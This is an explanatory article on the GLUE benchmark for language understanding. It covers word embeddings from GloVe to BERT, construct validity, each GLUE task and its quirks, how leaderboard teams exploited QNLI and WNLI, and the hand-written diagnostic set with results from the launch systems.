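# GLUE and SuperGLUE: what the benchmarks measure, and how they changed the evaluation of word embeddings

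## Word embeddings, language understanding tasks and test validity

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine English tasks for natural language processing (NLP) systems, which are computer systems that process text. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released it in April 2018, and Wang, Singh and colleagues describe it in *GLUE* (2018). Tasks in which a system must use the meaning of a text to choose an answer are usually called natural language understanding (NLU) tasks. In GLUE, a system reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and gives an answer. Its GLUE score is its average result over the nine tasks. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019.

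GLUE appeared in the same year as ELMo and BERT, two systems that changed how computers represent words. Much of GLUE's effect on the field depends on that change.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents a word. Many earlier systems gave each word only a position in a vocabulary: "lake" might be word 4,017 and "river" word 11,250, and nothing in those two numbers connects them. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, point out that such a scheme has no notion of similarity between words. Vectors supply one. Here are three invented ones, far shorter than real embeddings:

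- lake: (9, 1, 2)
- river: (8, 2, 1)
- school: (1, 9, 3)

The common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For lake and river, the top line is 72 + 2 + 2 = 76, the lengths are √86 and √69, and the cosine is 0.99. For lake and school, it is 0.27. Real vectors behave similarly. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives lake and river, and school and university, as pairs with close vectors. This helps because what a system learns about lakes from its training examples partly carries over to rivers.

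Word embeddings usually have between 50 and 300 numbers per word, according to *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). These numbers are computed from large bodies of text, on the principle that words with similar neighbours tend to have related meanings.

Mikolov and colleagues' method, word2vec, works by prediction. The vectors start out random. A simple network moves through the text and tries to guess each word from the four words before it and the four after it, and every wrong guess leads to a small correction of the vectors. Words that fit the same gaps drift together. (A second version runs the other way and guesses the neighbours from the word.)

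GloVe, the method of Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, starts from counts instead. In a collection of six billion words, the probability of finding "solid" near "ice" was 8.9 times the probability of finding it near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which has to do with both, it was 1.36, and for "fashion", which has to do with neither, 0.96. So the ratios separate ice from steam quite well. GloVe fits its vectors to the counts behind them:

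$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i*, $w_i$ is the vector for word *i*, $\tilde{w}_j$ is a second vector for word *j* as a neighbour, and the two *b* terms are corrections for individual words. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" encodes the ratios above.

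Both methods produce static embeddings, meaning that each word has one vector, which is the same in every sentence. This is a problem for words with several senses, such as "play". *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists the words whose GloVe vectors are closest to that of "play". They include "playing", "game", "players" and "football", and nearly all relate to sport and games. The theatrical sense is almost absent because a single vector has to represent every sense and the more common ones dominate.

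A contextual embedding is a vector for a word in a particular sentence. Peters and colleagues' system, ELMo, computes such vectors with two language models, one that reads left to right and predicts the next word, and one that reads right to left and predicts the previous word. A word's vector is a weighted sum of both models' internal states at that word. When Peters and colleagues took "play" from a sentence about a baseball fielder, the nearest match in a collection of other sentences was about a ballplayer's all-round game. For "play" in a sentence about an actress signing for Broadway, the nearest match was about actors with good roles in a successful play.

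Two well-chosen sentences are weak evidence, so "Deep contextualized word representations" also reports a test in which a system must pick the right dictionary sense for every ambiguous word in a text. ELMo's vectors scored 69.0 out of 100, compared with 65.9 for a rule that always picks the first sense in the dictionary and 70.1 for the best specialised system. The vectors do separate senses, but by a smaller margin than the "play" example suggests.

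### Pretraining, frozen features and fine-tuning

ELMo's language models learned from about 30 million sentences before they were used for any specific task. This stage is called pretraining, which means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text. It takes little human effort because the text itself supplies the right answers.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name that takes pretraining further. The model is a Transformer, a type of network that repeatedly updates the vector for each word using the vectors of the other words in the text. Pretraining selects 15% of the words and word fragments, hides most of them, and trains the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. The model also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. The training text was a collection of books (800 million words) and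 English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words).

A pretrained model can be used in two ways. In the first, a researcher freezes the model, runs the task's sentences through it, and feeds the resulting vectors as features to a separate, smaller system built for that task. ELMo is used this way, and word2vec and GloVe very often are too. In the second, called fine-tuning, the researcher adds a thin output layer to the model and continues training on labelled examples of the task, which produces a different model for each task. This training can change every parameter in the model, of which BERT has 110 million in its smaller version and 340 million in its larger one.

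Devlin and colleagues compared the two on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The measure was F1, which combines how many of the names a system finds with how many of its finds are correct. Fine-tuning the smaller BERT gave 96.4. Freezing it and using the vectors from its top four layers gave 96.1. Freezing it and using only the vectors at the very bottom, before the model has mixed in any context, gave 91.0. On this task context was worth about five points and retraining the whole model 0.3. (The frozen versions did have help, from a two-layer network on top that also reads the whole sentence.)

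If the vectors are frozen and the system on top stays the same, a better score is fairly good evidence of better vectors. Fine-tuning leaves no fixed vectors to evaluate, so the score measures the whole model.

Researchers still train static embeddings. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on recent text, partly because the 2014 set had no entry for "covid". They argue that static vectors remain useful where data or computing power is limited, and for interpretability research.

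### Inference pairs and test sets

One kind of task recurs throughout the history of GLUE. In natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the answer is "neutral". Wang and colleagues give this pair:

- Premise: I have never seen a hummingbird.
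- Hypothesis: I have never seen a hummingbird not flying.

The answer is entailment, since someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. If the two sentences are swapped, the answer becomes neutral, because a person who has only seen hummingbirds in flight has still seen hummingbirds. Both cases use the same words, so a system that only counts the words the sentences share cannot distinguish them. The hypothesis "I saw a hummingbird yesterday" would contradict the original premise.

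A benchmark is a large set of such pairs with correct answers and a rule for scoring. Its makers normally divide the examples into three parts. Researchers use the training set to adjust the model and the development set to choose between versions of it. Devlin and colleagues, for example, tried four learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the model) and kept the one that did best on the development set. The test set is for the final score, and it loses its value if researchers keep trying things out on it. To guard against this, GLUE's makers withhold the test answers. Researchers upload their system's answers to a website, which returns the scores. Devlin and colleagues made a single submission for each of their two models.

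The sizes vary enormously. MNLI, the largest NLI dataset in GLUE, has 393,000 training pairs, while another, RTE, has 2,500.

An in-distribution test uses examples from the same source as the training examples, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in some systematic way, such as subject, style or date. MNLI's "matched" test pairs come from the same kinds of text as its training pairs, and its "mismatched" pairs come from other kinds. The larger BERT scored 86.7% on the matched set and 85.9% on the mismatched set. The drop is small, but so is the change in the data, because the same project collected and labelled all the pairs. Carlson and colleagues found a larger drop when they trained a name-recognition system, using the 2014 GloVe vectors, on a dataset published in 2003. It scored 90.60 on that dataset's own test set and 84.25 on a modernised version with newer text.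 Out-of-distribution tests vary widely in how much they differ from the training data, so a small drop on a mildly different test is weak evidence of how a system will perform on a very different one.

### Validity and reliability

Language understanding, like many things people measure, cannot be observed directly. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) illustrates this with temperature. People cannot see the average energy of a substance's molecules, so they use thermometers, whose readings depend partly on the temperature and partly on the instrument's error. A benchmark score likewise depends partly on understanding and partly on the benchmark's error, but it is harder to interpret because researchers have no agreed definition of understanding, as physicists have for temperature.

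Psychologists, who have long had this problem with intelligence and personality, call the hidden quantity a construct. Construct validity, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues define it in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), is the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about that quantity. Four kinds of support for it will come up repeatedly:

- Content validity: the test covers the important parts of the ability. A driving test that consisted entirely of parking would fail here.
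- Convergent validity: results agree with other tests of the same ability. Two arithmetic exams should put roughly the same pupils at the top.
- Discriminant validity: results agree less with tests of other abilities. If marks on an arithmetic exam follow pupils' reading marks more closely than their marks on other arithmetic exams, it is probably a reading exam in disguise.
- Predictive validity: results forecast later performance. A university entrance exam has it if the high scorers go on to do better in their degrees.

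These checks can give surprising results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to detect social bias. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman both go to the gym, asks which of them is strong, and counts "not answerable" as correct. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This makes sense because a model can get the item wrong through careless reading as well as prejudice.

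In the same comparison, "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of each kind agreed among themselves. This result is harder to interpret. The tests may fail to separate two abilities, or the stronger models may simply be better at everything, in which case even perfect tests of the two would rank the models alike. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove the effect of general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a related problem. The "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extract from a table of benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size.

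Reliability is separate from validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, so a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but inaccurate. Benchmark results can be unreliable, and a one-point lead on a small task may be due to chance. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT model on small datasets was sometimes unstable, with the outcome depending on chance factors such as the order of the training examples, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set.

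Kearns also counts mislabelled answers and contamination (test questions that leak into a model's training data) as reliability problems. Contamination seems to be at least as much a validity problem, since a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time. Kearns hopes that combining many benchmarks of the same ability will even out the faults of each. That should work for independent faults, but much less well for faults the benchmarks share.

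Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers, most of them recent. They found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Wang and colleagues named their benchmark after language understanding, which raises the question of whether a GLUE score measures that construct or something easier that tends to go along with it. A second question is how GLUE changed the testing of word embeddings. Before GLUE, researchers commonly tested word vectors directly, against human ratings of word similarity or with analogy puzzles. An earlier suite of sentence tasks, SentEval, accepted only systems that encode each sentence separately as a vector. GLUE accepts any system that can read one or two sentences and answer, including one that uses no sentence vectors.

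## What GLUE contains and what it claims to measure

Wang and colleagues built GLUE to test for understanding that carries over from one task to another. They argue that language technology is most useful when it is "not exclusive to a single task, genre, or dataset". Most systems at the time handled one task and struggled with text from unfamiliar sources.

Wang and colleagues wanted good performance on GLUE to require a model to share a lot of knowledge, such as trained parameters, across all nine tasks, with only some components specific to each. They therefore included tasks with very little training data. Nobody can learn English from 2,500 sentence pairs, so a system that does well on such a task must have got most of its knowledge elsewhere, either from the other tasks or from pretraining. A team could still train nine separate models, but Wang and colleagues expected the small tasks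 to make that approach uncompetitive.

The published paper limits this prediction to separate models with no pretraining or other outside knowledge. *NLP Evaluation in the Time of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2022), a dissertation with a chapter on GLUE, states the prediction without that condition. This version is bolder because it covers separate models of every kind.

In a 2020 talk, *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, said the goal was a network that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task". Such a network would need only enough training examples to learn what the possible answers are.

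### The nine tasks

Five of the tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and the other four have more than 60,000.

| Task | Input | Output | Source of the text | Training / test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | One sentence | Acceptable English or not | Linguistics books and articles | 8,500 / 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | One sentence | Positive or negative | Film reviews | 67,000 / 1,800 | Accuracy |
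| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Two sentences | Same meaning or not | Online news | 3,700 / 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Two questions | Same meaning or not | The website Quora | 364,000 / 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | Two sentences | Similarity from 1 to 5 | Headlines, captions, NLI data | 7,000 / 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
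| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports | 393,000 / 20,000 | Accuracy, matched and mismatched |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Question and sentence | Sentence contains the answer or not | Wikipedia | 105,000 / 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Premise and hypothesis | Entailment or not | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 / 3,000 | Accuracy |
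| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Sentence with a pronoun, and a version with the pronoun replaced | Entailment or not | Fiction books (test set) | 634 / 146 | Accuracy |

"Acceptable" in CoLA is a linguist's term. "She gave the library a book" is acceptable, while "She donated the library a book" strikes many speakers as wrong, although its meaning is perfectly clear. (Both sentences are invented.)

For STS-B, people rated how similar the sentences in each pair are, and the system must predict those ratings. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the predictions and the human ratings is to a straight line. Spearman correlation measures only how closely the order of the pairs by predicted rating matches their order by human rating.

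RTE can be counterintuitive. In an example that Bowman shows, the premise reports the death from lung cancer of 44-year-old Dana Reeve, whose late husband was the actor Christopher Reeve. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." This is true, since a riding accident paralysed him in 1995, but the correct answer is "not entailment" because the premise does not mention the accident. Knowing more about the world could therefore hurt a system's performance on this example.

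CoLA's metric also needs some explanation. Suppose that 70 out of 100 test sentences are acceptable. A system that calls every sentence acceptable gets an accuracy of 70% without knowing any grammar. The Matthews correlation coefficient guards against this by using all four possible outcomes:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* is the number of acceptable sentences the system accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *TN* is the number of unacceptable sentences it rejects, and *FP* is the number it accepts. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing gives 0. For the system that accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

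Suppose a system accepts 63 of the 70 good sentences and rejects 12 of the 30 bad ones. Its accuracy is 75%, only five points above that of a system that accepts every sentence. The numerator of its Matthews correlation coefficient is 63 × 12 − 18 × 7 = 630, the denominator is √(81 × 70 × 30 × 19) ≈ 1,798, and the coefficient is 0.35. GLUE multiplies the coefficient by 100, so this system would score 35, about the same as the best launch system on CoLA.

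### Borrowed datasets

Wang and colleagues based all nine of GLUE's datasets on existing ones, which they chose because, in their view, the field had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. This is a sensible way to get a benchmark accepted, but it makes GLUE's coverage depend on what data was available. RTE, for example, merges data from the first, second, third and fifth rounds of a series of competitions. It leaves out the fourth round, whose data is not public, and the sixth and seventh, which do not fit the format.

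Four of the nine tasks use the inference format, and three more compare the meanings of two sentences. No task requires a system to read a whole document, hold a conversation or write a sentence. All the text is in English, and Wang adds that it does not cover every dialect and that it contains evidence of stereotypes, which a system may learn. This narrow coverage is a weakness in content validity. Nobody chose the tasks to cover a list of the parts of language understanding, although the separate diagnostic set did start from a list of linguistic phenomena.

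### How SQuAD became QNLI

Two of the tasks were not originally sentence-pair classification, so Wang and colleagues converted their examples into the inference format.

QNLI comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which annotators wrote questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia and a system has to find the exact answer in the paragraph. To convert it, Wang and colleagues paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph and dropped the pairs that had few words in common. The system only has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. Here is an invented case:

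- Question: When did the lighthouse open?
- Sentence A: The lighthouse first lit its lamp in 1874.
- Sentence B: The lighthouse is open to visitors when the weather allows.

Wang and colleagues looked for cases in which a wrong sentence shares more words with the question than the sentence containing the answer does. Half of the examples come from questions for which the most similar sentence was wrong. In the other half, the right sentence was the most similar, but a wrong one was a close second. To select these examples, they measured similarity with averaged GloVe vectors, which are static embeddings.

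QNLI is easier than SQuAD in that the system does not have to find the exact answer, but harder in that it sees only one sentence, which may not contain the answer. A SQuAD system can rely on the answer being somewhere in the paragraph.

The first release of QNLI removed some of that difficulty. Wang and colleagues mention only that a system could solve it as an easier task. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) shows that the easier task was ranking. Its system scores all the sentences paired with the same question and ranks first the one most likely to contain the answer, so it doesn't have to decide whether each sentence answers the question. With the same BERT model, switching from separate judgements to ranking raised accuracy on the development set from 90.5% to 96.1%.

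That release expired on 30 January 2019. Liu and colleagues' full system, MT-DNN, had scored 97.4% on it but scored only 92.9% on the replacement, slightly ahead of BERT's 92.4%.

The replacement did not end the practice. *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced a model of that name with BERT's design and better pretraining, reports that recent leaderboard entries searched the training set for candidate answers and compared them with one another. The RoBERTa team did the same for its own entry but used plain classification when comparing its model with BERT. *FreeLB* (2019), which presents a new training method, uses the same ranking approach and calls it one of the "tricks" needed for high performance on QNLI and WNLI. Leaderboard scores on QNLI from this period therefore partly reflect an easier task than the one GLUE's makers described.

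Other benchmarks still use this method. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish version of QNLI for which a language model wrote questions and answers on about 24,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question is paired with a sentence that contains the answer and with another from the same paragraph that does not. If both pairs are in the same test set, a system could again compare them and choose the better one.

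### How Winograd schemas became WNLI

WNLI has worse problems. It comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a collection of sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. An invented example:

- Tom beat Jim at chess because he had practised.
- Tom lost to Jim at chess because he had practised.

"He" is Tom in the first sentence and Jim in the second. In the original challenge, a system chooses between the two names. For WNLI, Wang and colleagues made hypotheses by replacing the pronoun with each name, so "Tom had practised" follows from the first sentence but not from the second. A system judges each hypothesis separately and could accept both names, so a WNLI score doesn't convert to a score on the original challenge.

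Now suppose that the first sentence is in the training set and the second is in the development set, both with the hypothesis "Tom had practised". A model that has memorised the hypothesis together with its answer will get the development example wrong. Wang and colleagues found that WNLI has this flaw, which they call a "data quirk". Two of their systems got 9.9% on the development set, which is 7 right out of 71, when tossing a coin would get about half. (Reversing all their answers would have given 90%, which would have meant just as little.)

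About 65% of the 146 examples in the WNLI test set have the answer "not entailment", so a system that always gives that answer scores 65.1%. None of the launch systems scored higher, and Liu and colleagues note that no submitted system had done so by February 2019. BERT's listed score is also 65.1 because Devlin and colleagues trained no model for WNLI and submitted the more common answer for every example.

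Some later teams avoided this problem by changing the task. The FreeLB team, for example, trained on a separately prepared version of the Winograd data and ranked the candidates against each other. Many others leave WNLI out. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), which uses GLUE to compare training methods, calls this standard practice. Two published "GLUE averages" may therefore cover different tasks.

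### Submitting answers

The GLUE website marks uploaded answers, shows a score for each task, and ranks systems by their average score. Teams may submit at most twice a day, so that they cannot easily tune their systems to the test set by trial and error. The limit slows this tuning but does not prevent it, since it still allows more than 700 submissions a year.

The test labels are also only partly secret. Wang and colleagues obtained unpublished test labels for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI. For the other five tasks, a team that wanted to cheat might have found some of the answers in the original datasets.

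### The launch systems

The simplest system Wang and colleagues tested averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence and passes the result to a small trained classifier. It scored 58.9. Sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, scored higher. The best of them, GenSen, was trained on a mixture of tasks that included NLI and scored 66.2.

The highest score, 70.0, went to a system that combined ELMo's vectors with attention and joint training on all nine tasks. Attention here means comparing each word in one sentence with each word in the other. In joint training, the tasks share one network for reading sentences, and each task has its own small classifier on top. At each training step, the program picks one task at random, in proportion to the size of its dataset, and trains on examples from it. It therefore picks MNLI about 620 times as often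 as WNLI. To compensate, it gives more weight to errors on small tasks.

Did the sharing help? Wang compares six designs, each trained jointly and as separate models. (The scores differ a little from those in the published paper because they use the first release of QNLI.) Joint training improved four of the designs and made two worse. The design with ELMo and attention rose from 64.8 to 69.0, and much of the gain came from small datasets:

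- RTE rose from 50.4%, about the level of coin-tossing, to 61.2%.
- STS-B rose from about 55 to 72.
- CoLA fell from 35.0 to 18.9, possibly because no other GLUE task is about grammar.

The comparison somewhat favours joint training, since Wang did not tune the separate models for their individual tasks. An earlier version of the GLUE paper, which used a different training procedure, reported the opposite result, with 60.3 for separate models and 56.7 for the best joint one.

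On the development sets in the published paper, the joint version of the ELMo-and-attention design scored 67.3 overall and the separate version 67.9. The joint version trailed because of WNLI, where it scored 22.5 and the separate version 56.3. Without WNLI, the joint version led by 72.9 to 69.4. Sharing across tasks probably helped the better designs, mostly on the small tasks.

### Pretraining or sharing across tasks

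Larger gains soon came from elsewhere. The scores below are on the test set, and all but the first come from Liu and colleagues.

| System | Training on the GLUE tasks | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Best launch system (ELMo and attention) | Joint | 70.0 |
| GPT, an early pretrained model from OpenAI | Separate copy for each task | 72.8 |
| BERT, larger version | Separate copy for each task except WNLI | 80.5 |
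| MT-DNN, which starts from BERT | Joint | 81.7 |
| MT-DNN with further fine-tuning | Joint, then a separate copy for each task | 82.7 |

BERT beat the best system at GLUE's launch by 10.5 points without any joint training on the GLUE tasks. Its score comes from eight separate networks that started with the same pretrained parameters, plus a fixed answer on WNLI.

MT-DNN comes closest to a direct test of sharing across tasks, because Liu and colleagues added joint training to BERT. This raised the GLUE score by 1.2 points, and fine-tuning a separate copy for each task added another point. More than half of the total gain came from RTE, where accuracy rose from 70.1% to 81.4%, while accuracy on MNLI's matched test set stayed at 86.7%. MT-DNN also has different output layers, but these explain little of the improvement on RTE. On the development set, they raised RTE accuracy only from 71.1%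 to 72.0%, and adding joint training raised it to 83.4%.

So the small tasks did benefit from sharing, as GLUE's makers had hoped. But RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, and MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples, so much of the gain on RTE may come from additional NLI training. The same table shows that a version of GPT first trained on another labelled dataset improved from 56.0% to 69.1% on RTE, so a gain of this size does not require training on nine tasks. CoLA, which has no closely similar task in GLUE, fell from 60.5 to 58.9 under joint training and reached 62.5 only after separate fine-tuning.

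Liu and colleagues also tried MT-DNN, starting from the smaller BERT, on new datasets, including SciTail, a set of NLI pairs made from science questions. With 23 training examples, MT-DNN scored 81.9% and BERT scored 51.2%. With all 23,596, the scores were 95.7% and 94.3%. MT-DNN had already trained on several hundred thousand NLI pairs from GLUE, while BERT had trained on none. The large gap with 23 examples is therefore good evidence of transfer between datasets for the same task, but much weaker evidence of general understanding.

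A few months later, RoBERTa made joint training look unnecessary. Its developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task, on only that task's training data, and got the best results to date on all nine development sets. Their leaderboard entry also used no joint training, although many competing entries did. In 2022, Wang concluded that scaling up pretraining had been the most consistently effective way to make progress on GLUE.

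The published paper's prediction that separate models with no outside knowledge would fall behind was therefore right. The broader version was wrong, since separate models did very well once each started from a good pretrained network. GLUE's rules allowed this because, as Bowman explains, the benchmark leaves the choice of experimental design to its users.

Pretraining is also a form of sharing, because all the copies start with the same knowledge of English. But a GLUE score does not measure how much of a system's ability came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. Bowman's ideal network would need only enough examples to learn what the possible answers are. MNLI has three possible answers and 393,000 training examples, enough for a system to also learn patterns specific to that dataset.

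## The diagnostic set for analysing errors

A system's accuracy on MNLI does not show which kinds of sentence it gets wrong. GLUE therefore includes a diagnostic set of about 1,100 NLI examples, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand and tagged with the linguistic phenomena they involve. The set has no training data, so teams run their MNLI classifier on it and upload the answers with the rest of their submission. The website shows the results by category. These results do not count towards the GLUE score.

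For BERT, the results apply directly only to the copy fine-tuned on MNLI, not to the copies fine-tuned to classify grammar or film reviews.

### Writing the pairs

Wang and colleagues modelled the diagnostic set mainly on FraCaS, a test suite from 1996. FraCaS has 346 problems, each with one to five statements and a question answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" (AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi, 2025, *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena*). It tested linguistic theories with minimal, uniform examples. Wang and colleagues based their list of phenomena roughly on FraCaS but wanted more varied sentences.

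They began with a phenomenon and looked in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers for a sentence that would show it after a small change. They edited the sentence in two ways, changing as little as possible, to produce a pair. Then they labelled the pair twice, with each sentence taking a turn as the premise. One published pair reads as follows, except that both sentences go on to cite a Starbucks spokesperson:

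- Sentence 1: The timing of the meeting has not been set.
- Sentence 2: The timing of the meeting has not been considered.

With sentence 1 as the premise, the answer is neutral, because the company may have discussed several times without choosing one. With sentence 2 as the premise, the answer is entailment, because nobody can set a time without considering it. As with the hummingbird pair, counting shared words cannot tell the two examples apart. (Swapping is less useful for contradictions, since if one sentence contradicts another, the reverse is also true.)

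Some of the sentences did not come from real text. The samples that AL Jallad and colleagues reproduce include a group marked "artificial". One example pairs "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" with the same sentence using "someone" instead of "everyone".

Wang and colleagues sorted the phenomena into four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples | An illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
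| Lexical semantics | Word meaning | 368 | "I almost finished the book" contradicts "I finished the book" |
| Predicate-argument structure | How the parts of a sentence fit together | 424 | "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke" |
| Logic | Negation, "and", "or", "if", quantities, time | 364 | "Mary left before John entered" entails "John entered after Mary left" |
| Knowledge | Facts and common sense | 284 | Hikes around Mount Fuji are hikes in Japan |

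The category counts add up to 1,440 because an example can belong to several categories. The Starbucks pair, for instance, has tags from both lexical semantics and logic. The four categories are divided into 33 narrower phenomena, which average roughly 44 examples each, or somewhat more.

### A correlation for three answers

In the whole set, 42% of the labels are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. Because the labels are unbalanced, Wang and colleagues use R3, Jan Gorodkin's 2004 extension of the Matthews correlation coefficient to three or more classes:

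$$R_3 = \frac{c\,s - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\right)}}$$

Here *s* is the number of examples and *c* is the number the system labels correctly. For each of the three labels *k*, $p_k$ is the number of examples to which the system gives that label, and $t_k$ is the number for which it is the correct label. Scores of 1 and 0 mean the same as in the two-class version.

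Suppose 100 examples have the same mix of labels as the full set. A system answers "entailment" 60 times, "neutral" 25 times and "contradiction" 15 times, and is right 54 times. The sum in the numerator is 60 × 42 + 25 × 35 + 15 × 23 = 3,740. Dividing this by 100 gives 37.4, the average number of correct answers the system would get if it gave the same answers in random order. The numerator is 5,400 − 3,740 = 1,660, the denominator is √(5,550 × 6,482) ≈ 5,998, and R3 is 0.28. Published tables usually multiply R3 by 100, as the figures below do.

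### Checking the examples

In many NLI datasets, a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. To check the diagnostic set for this problem, Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers only on hypotheses, one from MNLI and one from SNLI, an older NLI dataset. On the diagnostic set, the SNLI classifier got 32.7% and the MNLI classifier 36.4%, both close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. This is good evidence that the hypothesis cues in those two datasets do not predict the labels in the diagnostic set. The diagnostic set could still have cues of its own, which classifiers trained on other data could not have learned.

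Six NLP researchers also labelled 50 of the pairs in both directions, giving 100 examples. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average R3 was 80.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself. For example, "John gave Gary a dollar" contradicts "Gary gave John a dollar" if both sentences describe the same event, but the two men could also have handed the dollar back and forth. GLUE's makers have a rule for such cases but, as AL Jallad and colleagues report, admit that it is imperfect. They suggest that anyone who dislikes the rule merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "not entailment" label, since most of the doubtful cases lie between those two.

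### What the launch systems got wrong

The table compares some of the launch systems. The systems in the middle four rows use the same basic network, trained separately for each task. A negative number means the system did worse than chance.

| System | GLUE score | Whole diagnostic set | "All" and "every" | Double negation | Restrictivity | Downward monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 58.9 | 9 | 3 | 13 | −15 | −11 |
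| Network with GloVe | 63.9 | 21 | 70 | 4 | −15 | 12 |
| Network with ELMo | 66.4 | 20 | 70 | 42 | −26 | −3 |
| Network with GloVe and attention | 63.9 | 25 | 50 | 21 | −8 | −3 |
| Network with ELMo and attention | 66.5 | 28 | 85 | 42 | −26 | −3 |
| Same, trained jointly on all tasks | 70.0 | 22 | 70 | 5 | −26 | −3 |

The best diagnostic score was 28, far below the researchers' 80. The system with the highest GLUE score got only 22. Wang and colleagues suspect that joint training on the other tasks interfered with MNLI, and the jointly trained system was indeed less accurate on MNLI than its separately trained counterpart.

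Without attention, replacing GloVe embeddings with ELMo raised the GLUE score by 2.5 points but barely changed the diagnostic result. Adding attention to the GloVe network left the GLUE score unchanged but raised the diagnostic result by four points. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention is especially important for generalisation in NLI. Four points is a small difference on 1,100 examples, but the comparison suggests that the two scores measure partly different things.

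The results for single phenomena need more caution. Several systems have identical scores on restrictivity or downward monotonicity, which suggests that these categories have too few examples to allow many different scores. High scores can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that a system could often do well on the examples about "all" and "every" by relying on such words as cues.

### Why "no" reverses the answer

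In an upward monotone position, a true sentence stays true when a phrase is replaced with a more general one, so "I have a small dog" entails "I have a dog". "No" creates a downward monotone position, where the replacement must be more specific. "I have no dogs" entails "I have no small dogs", but the reverse does not hold, because the speaker may own a large dog. "Not" has the same effect in the Starbucks pair, where "set" is more specific than "considered".

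Wang and colleagues examined the predictions and found that the systems treated a deleted word, or a switch between a general and a specific word, as a sign of entailment, but applied the rule for upward monotone sentences everywhere. Such a system accepts the inference from "no small dogs" to "no dogs" and rejects the valid inference in the other direction. It gets both examples wrong, which is how a score can fall below zero. The rule works for most simple positive statements, so a system could plausibly learn it from ordinary training data.

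Restrictivity concerns whether a modifier limits which things are meant or only describes them. Finishing all the homework due today does not entail finishing all the homework, because "due today" limits which homework is meant. Getting rid of "all those pesky bedbugs" does entail getting rid of all those bedbugs. A system that predicts entailment whenever a modifier is deleted will get the homework example wrong.

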